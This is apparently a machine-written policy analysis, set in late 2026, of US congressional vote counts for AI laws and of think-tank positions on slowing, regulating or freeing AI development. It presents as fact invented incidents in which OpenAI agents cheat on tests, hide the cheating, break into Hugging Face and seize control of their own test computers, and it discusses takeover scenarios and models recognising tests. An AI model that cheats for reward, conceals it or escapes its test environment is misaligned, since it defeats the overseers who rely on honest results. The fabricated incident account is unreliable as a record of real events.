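A bill needs a simple majority in each house, but in the Senate most bills also need 60 votes to end debate. Trump can veto whatever passes, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of the votes in both houses. If every member votes and every Democrat agrees, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Needed from outside the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
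| House hearings, subpoenas or a select committee | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Senate vote to confirm or reject an official | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

Overriding a veto looks harder in the Senate, where it would take a quarter of the Republicans, than in the House, where it would take 18%. The House figure could fall slightly, because the count of 259 to 173 leaves three seats unassigned. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one, and some will. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported, wants federal legislation to protect innovation and competitiveness.

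Starting in January, committee leaders can use the majority's own powers, including congressional subpoenas, which Trump cannot veto. Wiblin suggests making company staff say under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Their answers could supply some of the evidence that opponents of early regulation say is missing.

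Four Republican senators might well support incident reporting, audits or liability for hacking. Josh Hawley has written a liability bill with a Democrat, and Wiblin counts John Kennedy of Louisiana among the Republicans who have pushed for action. But a bill with 60 votes would become law only if Trump accepted it. He might accept reporting rules in return for a national law that overrides state ones, as his March framework proposed. Owen Daniels of CSET told AP that Democrats might do well to look for common ground with that framework. The exchange could also lose votes. If overriding state laws gained ten Republican votes but lost eight Democratic ones, the bill would have 58 votes and fail.

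Chip controls have the best chance of getting the 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes needed to override a veto, because both parties already want them and the defence bill is hard to veto. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days, by 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. A duty to protect models from theft might get as much support, since hardly anyone in Congress wants China to copy them. Wiblin, who is an advocate, sees signs that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches could also win supermajorities, but he is less sure of these, and no vote has tested them.

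The Sanders–Casar bill probably can't get 60 votes in the Senate, and it may not have a majority among House Democrats. Mandatory approval before release, as in Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, also seems unlikely to win a veto-proof majority, because Trump's June order explicitly ruled out licensing and few Republicans have opposed him on it. Wiblin guesses that only another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face would change this. If he is right, it is worth drafting bills carefully now, before such an incident frightens legislators.

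### Who in Congress would do the work

In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Moran asked witnesses in 2025 about AI systems that conduct AI research. More than two dozen members have joined the caucus. They plan to help write bills. They also plan to use their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened when an AI system malfunctions, and to brief Congress.

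A caucus is a voluntary group of legislators with no power to compel testimony, so a company can decline to answer its questions. Its members could still be useful in an emergency, because most of their colleagues would be learning the subject from scratch.

A select committee could have subpoena power and its own staff. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker in January, had not ruled one out, but some incoming committee chairs have lobbied to keep their present jurisdictions. The present arrangement splits the work among committees. For example, House leaders sent the Sanders–Casar bill to the oversight committee, while its Senate companion went to the commerce committee. But a new committee would need months to hire experts, and it might only be able to investigate, like the select committee on China, which has no authority to send bills to the floor. The Senate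 is also undecided. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both houses. Schumer has not stated a position.

A reasonable compromise would be a select committee that investigates incidents while the existing committees keep their bills. The chairs who object would lose less jurisdiction, and the House could set up the committee without the Senate or the president.

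### Is public opinion a reason to act?

Public support makes a restriction more legitimate. Everyone is exposed to the risks of AI and would lose out if its progress slowed, so everyone should have a say. Public opinion also matters because experts may be able to estimate the chance of catastrophe, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance other people should accept in exchange for better medicines or a stronger economy.

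The polls do not show that the danger is real. OpenAI's agents would have broken into Hugging Face whatever Americans thought about the pace of AI development. Voters can judge for themselves a data centre that raises their bills or keeps them awake, but they depend on companies, researchers and journalists for information about loss of control. Many people are presumably worried because insiders have said they are worried, so a legislator who cites both expert warnings and the polls as evidence of danger is counting some of the same evidence twice.

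Public concern about a risk can also support policies that do nothing to reduce it. Members of Congress who vote to limit electricity charges can tell constituents that they have acted on AI, even though the limit would not require frontier developers to do any new testing or reporting.

A new group called Irreplaceable hopes to turn the concern into a demand for a halt to all frontier development. It has begun a campaign costing at least $1 million, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. That movement was very popular, and in 1983 the House passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a freeze. Neither superpower adopted one, but in 1987 the two agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles. Historians still argue about how much the freeze movement contributed to that agreement.

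## Late 2026: What think tanks recommend, and how their arguments compare

Campaigners who want a freeze got some support in November 2026 from Paul Christiano, who argued in three public lectures in Toronto that developers should probably slow down now. Christiano helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible. He headed safety at CAISI, the US government's testing body, from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

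Other think tanks and commentators gave different answers that year. Some wanted governments to prepare for several futures without committing to one, some wanted AI regulated much like any other technology, and some wanted developers left mostly alone.

### Slow down now

Christiano told his audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue goals decide what happens on Earth, and a president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen fighting the US military.

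He expects the danger to arrive quickly because AI is starting to do AI research. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he compared this with mathematics, where he said AI-driven advances in October had surpassed those of the previous decade. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but companies are putting far more money into automating it.

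Speed would matter less if developers could control what they build. They train models by rewarding high scores, and Christiano thinks this produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. In July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ended up controlling the computers running their own test. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course, except that the agents would also treat people as obstacles and aim for complete control. When Michael Cohen made this argument to British MPs in 2023, he had to use a story about a bear, but Christiano could cite an incident report.

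He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but he hoped it was much lower in practice. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that, if nobody slows down, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and thinks the risk of losing control in that year is nearer 10% than 1%. These estimates are reasonably consistent, since a third times a half is about 17% and precautions would lower that.

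That doesn't make the estimates accurate. Christiano himself said that there is no set of similar past events to calculate from, so any number is somebody's opinion. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable", which is about right, but a risk can be large even if nobody can quantify it.

Many people will doubt that an AI that cheats on a test would go on to seize power. Zvi, who accepts most of the argument, says such an incident could end harmlessly. The agent might stop once it had its score, or hold back because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage became irreversible. But companies will run many agents, and only one group would have to keep going to cause such damage.

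A pause is most useful when systems are close to dangerous and researchers know what to test for, so someone could accept all of this and still want to wait. Christiano wants to slow down earlier, until companies and governments have the security and institutions they would need to stop later. If a company built a very powerful model and then held it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance the model or the methods behind it would leak or be stolen. That risk is a better reason to slow down early than the harm AI agents have done so far, which he described as "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

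If developers carry on at full speed for a year and no superintelligence appears, that would be only weak evidence against Christiano's estimate of one in three, because he thought that result twice as likely as not. Someone who started out thinking his estimate and a sceptic's 1% were equally likely to be right should lower their confidence in his from 50% to about 40%. Better evidence could come from inside the companies. Christiano relies on data from Anthropic and METR which suggest that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed over the past 6–12 months. His case would be much weaker if that acceleration stalled while AI was doing more and more of the research, or if developers found a penalty for cheating that reliably stopped it.

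Some groups want more than a slowdown. Aaron Scher of MIRI, quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), expects superintelligence built with current methods to go "catastrophically wrong". *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. Scher admits that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work. MIRI has reversed its position since 2016, when it advised the White House against broad regulation.

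Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks fewer than ten people, mainly company heads and a few national leaders, could bring about a slowdown by agreeing to it. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, he complains that the company heads will consider only steps that others take too. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes a strong case for restraint in principle but is fairly pessimistic about achieving it within one country, and more so between countries.

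Even with a slowdown, change could be rapid. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, wants the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that even under his plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

### Keep options open

Researchers at RAND think it is too early to choose one strategy. Chessen compares seven standard approaches to superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration. He argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions and has its own typical way of failing.

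His colleague Jim Mitre had already described two of these failures in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). A crash programme to build AGI might provoke China into racing. A moratorium would address the danger of a rogue system, but might let China or another country get ahead and weaponise the technology. Chessen's own strategy, Freedom of Action, is to build and secure America's advantage without committing too early or too late, since either would remove choices.

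A government that keeps its options open may lose the option of stopping AI companies, because they keep building while it waits. If Christiano's estimates are right, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law may pass it too late to matter. A government that wants to be able to act later therefore has to prepare in advance, with people who can test models, laboratories that can resist spies, and legislation ready for a vote. It also has to say what finding would lead it to act, which the White House plan of 2016 did not do.

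This position would be hard to defend if one of the disputed assumptions were settled. For example, if tests showed that nobody could control the next generation of models, it would be foolish to keep acceleration on the list.

In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), they explain that governments behave unpredictably when they believe the first country to reach AGI will dominate the world. A government that thought it was about to lose the race permanently might, for instance, attack its rival's data centres.

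The other paper, *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience*, makes resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, the central goal of policy. RAND (2026) contrasts this with the existing wait-and-see approach to AI, which it says has failed to strengthen society or its institutions.

### RAND's games and Carpenter's insurers

RAND also ran 26 games about the arrival of AGI between April 2025 and May 2026. In a typical game, 10 to 16 former officials, business and civil society leaders, and researchers spent two hours responding to an invented crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment benefits could keep up. They also noticed that income tax revenue would shrink just as demand for public spending rose, and they feared that a few AI companies would become too powerful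 to oversee. They saw no good way to compete with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and adopting it more slowly could mean losing ground abroad.

RAND recommends that the government learn to evaluate frontier models without relying on what companies report. It also recommends that the government plan how to deal with dominant AI companies in an emergency, and that Congress approve spending powers in advance, to take effect when job losses pass a threshold.

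The games are no evidence that AGI is coming, because the scenarios assumed it. The scenarios were also about the economy, business and civil society, so it isn't surprising that players talked more about jobs and taxes than about loss of control. An AI tool wrote the first synthesis of the notes and might have smoothed over disagreements between players, although RAND says the findings then went through a review. Games like these are better at exposing gaps in policy. When group after group finds that unemployment benefits would arrive too late, that finding is useful to officials even if something other than AGI eventually causes mass unemployment.

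*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) suggests a cheap way to prepare for the most severe AI risks. The federal government has for years required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost, and Carpenter wants it to require the same for these risks. Treasury officials might describe an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a large cloud company for a week, and each insurer would add up what it would have to pay out. The totals could replace some of the invented numbers in calculations about whether to act now or wait.

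This would work best for cyberattacks. Insurers would mainly estimate the size of a loss, which is easier than estimating its probability. No insurance policy covers humanity losing control of its future, so the exercise would miss the losses that worry Christiano most.

The most detailed programme for preparation comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that usually campaigns for faster innovation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. In 2016 the White House claimed that almost all sensible near-term policies met this standard. Fist and colleagues are more careful and require each policy to meet it.

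They add four other tests. A measure should:

- target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

If slowing down becomes necessary, they would define the level of automated research at which severe risk begins. Companies that passed that level would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to getting existing products into wider use.

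### Regulate AI like other technologies

AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the theory behind this position. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and adopting them, because the three happen at different speeds. A hospital might take ten years to reorganise itself around a program that reads scans well.

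Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual description of superintelligence incoherent. They want governments to reduce their uncertainty about AI and to make society more resilient. They also argue that drastic action against uncontrollable AI would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal. Christiano can reply that treating AI as normal would do harm if it turns out to be uncontrollable, but neither argument shows which mistake is more likely.

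*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, is blunter. "p(Doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. The two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers arguing with environmentalists who predict that technology will bring ruin. They accept that AI could help people do terrible damage and object only to making extinction the standard. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads. Those warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, and the writers are surely right that a government should care about that whether or not anyone survives.

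They are less convincing about misalignment, which is when AI behaves in ways people do not intend. They call the idea incoherent because people apply it both to a model that obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that hacks a website against instructions. Researchers generally call the first case misuse, which removes most of the contradiction. They also object that there is no single human will for AI to be aligned with. That is a real difficulty for anyone who wants AI to settle moral questions, but it does not apply to the July attack, which neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted.

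Their account of that attack is very close to Christiano's. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. The writers conclude that this was an extreme test, like pushing a prototype aircraft until it fails, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products sold with reasonable safeguards. Christiano, however, concludes that the same kind of training will produce worse behaviour in stronger models.

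The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) recommends that Congress require companies to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially, clarify who is liable when AI harms outsiders, and fund research on alignment and on testing high-risk models. It also recommends that the executive branch improve the defences of critical infrastructure.

Governments already have plenty of AI misuse to deal with. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* lists recent disclosures by Anthropic, including that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships and that military researchers had tried to use it to create bioweapons. GZERO calls these crisis risks and wants regulation, "not bunkers".

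The best evidence against this position would be a serious escape by an ordinary product with its safeguards on. Economic change within a few years, rather than decades, would also count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who tried to make predictions that could test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

### Leave development largely free

President Trump was the most powerful supporter of this position in 2026. When a reporter asked him in September whether he worried about AI leading to human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any," and added that he was concerned about what would happen if America didn't win, according to Sanger and Volz in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

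Competition with China gives no reason to reject rules that barely slow anyone down, so supporters of the position also need an argument about government. Adam Thierer made a general version of this argument in *Permissionless Innovation*, a 2014 book from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre in Virginia. He argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that officials should usually deal with problems as they arise.

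The argument that government is too incompetent to do better has three parts. The first is that officials know less about AI than developers do, and that what they know is often out of date by the time a rule takes effect.

The second problem is that incentives will tend to make officials with the power to approve models too cautious. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster may lose his job, but one who delays a model that would have helped to find a cure for a disease suffers nothing, because nobody can identify the patients who would have lived. Economists have long made the same complaint about drug regulators.

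Finally, a licensing office would decide who may build an extremely valuable technology, so politicians and large companies would try to control the office. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger because he expects AI to influence all the information people receive.

Washington gave some grounds for these worries in 2026. The administration kept its framework for testing models secret and put a lawyer with no background in technology in charge of coordinating AI policy. Fist and colleagues want the government to do more, but they worry that it will regulate in counterproductive ways. They also warned that a public backlash could produce crude measures such as broad bans on new data centres, and in November voters in a few places approved such bans.

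But governments can hire competent people. Christiano and Irving both took senior jobs in government testing bodies. Anyone making this argument also has to compare officials with whoever would decide in their place, and after the escapes of 2026 that isn't a very high standard.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how accurate a licensing office would need to be. Suppose developers submit 100 models, two of them dangerous, and the office blocks 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. On average it blocks 1.4 dangerous models and 9.8 safe ones, so it does more good than harm if releasing a dangerous model is more than seven times as bad as blocking a safe one. An office that blocked models at random would block an average of 49 safe models for every dangerous one, so a dangerous release would have to be more than 49 times as bad.

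In this example, the office's competence determines whether to support it only for people whose ratio is between 7 and 49. Someone who thinks a dangerous model could kill millions should prefer even an incompetent office to none, while someone who expects at most a few expensive outages might reject even a competent one. Either could support an office that only tests models and publishes the results.

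Some critics of AI alarm, such as Omaar of ITIF, do support that much. Their suspicion of government applies mainly to restriction.

The case for leaving developers alone would be weaker if a company that had broken no law caused harm that no court could remedy, or if government testers kept finding dangerous flaws that developers had missed.

### Several answers from one think tank

Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank, disagree about both the danger and what to do about it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) welcomed the Paris summit's move away from existential risk, arguing that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent problems. But it also said that it is crucial for policymakers to understand the existential threat as AI approaches human abilities.

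In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (July 2026) rejected both industry self-regulation and strict approval before release. They wanted a law mainly to restore public trust, which they thought American technology needed to flourish. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticised reliance on companies to regulate themselves in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026). After the White House accord, he objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) that it let companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

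Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a podcast with Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan, discusses whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats. Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* (2026), a collection of its scholars' views, asks in its full title both whether the threat is real and whether regulation can prevent it. People can support a law without answering the first question. Wheeler's objection to the accord, for example, would also apply to a company whose models could, at worst, lose people's savings.

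### Three disputed facts

| | How fast is AI improving? | Do the 2026 incidents reveal a general problem? | Can government regulate competently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down now | Superintelligence is possible within a year or a few years | Yes, and it will get worse as models improve | Not yet, so developers should wait |
| Keep options open | Too uncertain to bet on | Possibly | Only if it prepares |
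| Regulate like other technologies | Methods improve quickly, but society changes over decades | Mostly careless testing | Yes, with familiar tools |
| Leave development free | Quickly, so America must stay ahead | Not one that needs new rules | No |

Much of the disagreement comes from different views about how quickly AI will advance. The Federation of American Scientists notes in its *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) that people who expect superintelligence soon may see a need for a "revolutionary" approach to regulation.

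Recent evidence favours Christiano on how quickly models improve. Fist and colleagues, who are more cautious than he is, report that AI's abilities double about every seven months in software development and about every five in cybersecurity. This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption would be slow. In the podcast, Christiano also had to address why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

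But Christiano's scenario doesn't depend on adoption by hospitals or banks, because an AI company that automates its own research can build a dangerous system before most of the economy has changed. What matters most is therefore how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies. Fist and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards full automation, but are less sure how much this would speed up improvements in AI's abilities or whether it would create severe risks.

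The Korea Times editorial cites follow-up analyses that blamed the incidents on oversight and engineering flaws. It adds that AI-enabled hackers have mostly used traditional methods, only faster or with more sophistication. Both points are fair, but neither explains why the agents were trying to cheat. The editorial also says that newer models often do better than older ones on safety tests, but models can recognise a test, which makes those results less reassuring.

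Some people dismiss the warnings because of who gives them. GZERO points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they benefit if people think their models are immensely powerful. A slower pace would also suit companies that are struggling to finance and build enough data centres. Big Technology replies that talk of extinction is terrible marketing because it invites hearings and construction bans. Each argument may be true of some companies some of the time. Readers can learn from the July attack without settling the question of motive, because METR investigated it independently.

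People who want to slow AI development and people who want no new rules both doubt the government's competence to manage AI. Christiano thinks that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong, and concludes that nobody should build dangerous AI until they are. Supporters of free development conclude instead that officials shouldn't try to regulate it. Choosing between these conclusions requires a view about how dangerous AI is.

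### Measures with support from several camps

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to turn a polarised argument into work on concrete strategies. There is already a fair amount of agreement in the published recommendations.

The argument for resilience is the strongest. Narayanan and Kapoor, RAND, Fist and colleagues, and the Korea Times all want to make society harder to damage. Better computer security protects a water company from ordinary criminals as well as from AI agents, and people can agree to pay for it whatever they believe about superintelligence. But resilience does little against the kind of takeover Christiano worries about, in which AI systems could overpower governments.

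Protecting models from theft appeals both to people who fear China and to people who fear loss of control. Both groups would probably support vetting staff and securing laboratories. But to Zvi, it seems impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once it runs on three companies' clouds, across a substantial fraction of the world's AI chips. If he is right, strict security would mean keeping the best models off the market, which would in effect restrict development. People who support security to win the race might not accept that.

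Those who agree on incident reporting disagree about who should read the reports. The Korea Times calls for confidential disclosure. Fist and colleagues want the government and the public to see more of what happens when AI automates AI research. Confidential reports might be more candid, but another company about to run the same faulty test would get no warning.

Audits have even broader support, partly because the word covers very different proposals. Under the White House accord, companies choose their own auditors. Gabriel Weil, writing in the same magazine as Carpenter, calls this a conflict of interest. He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money. Felix Choussat, another contributor, wants American and Chinese auditors to have comprehensive access to both countries' leading AI companies, so that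 each country can check that the other has slowed down.

People in all four camps can also support a government laboratory that tests frontier models, but they would disagree about what to do if it found something alarming. Christiano would want developers to be able to stop, and Fist and colleagues would give developers incentives to move people onto safer work. The Korea Times would presumably expect the developer to fix the fault with known security methods. Under Trump's June order, officials could warn the developer but not block the release.
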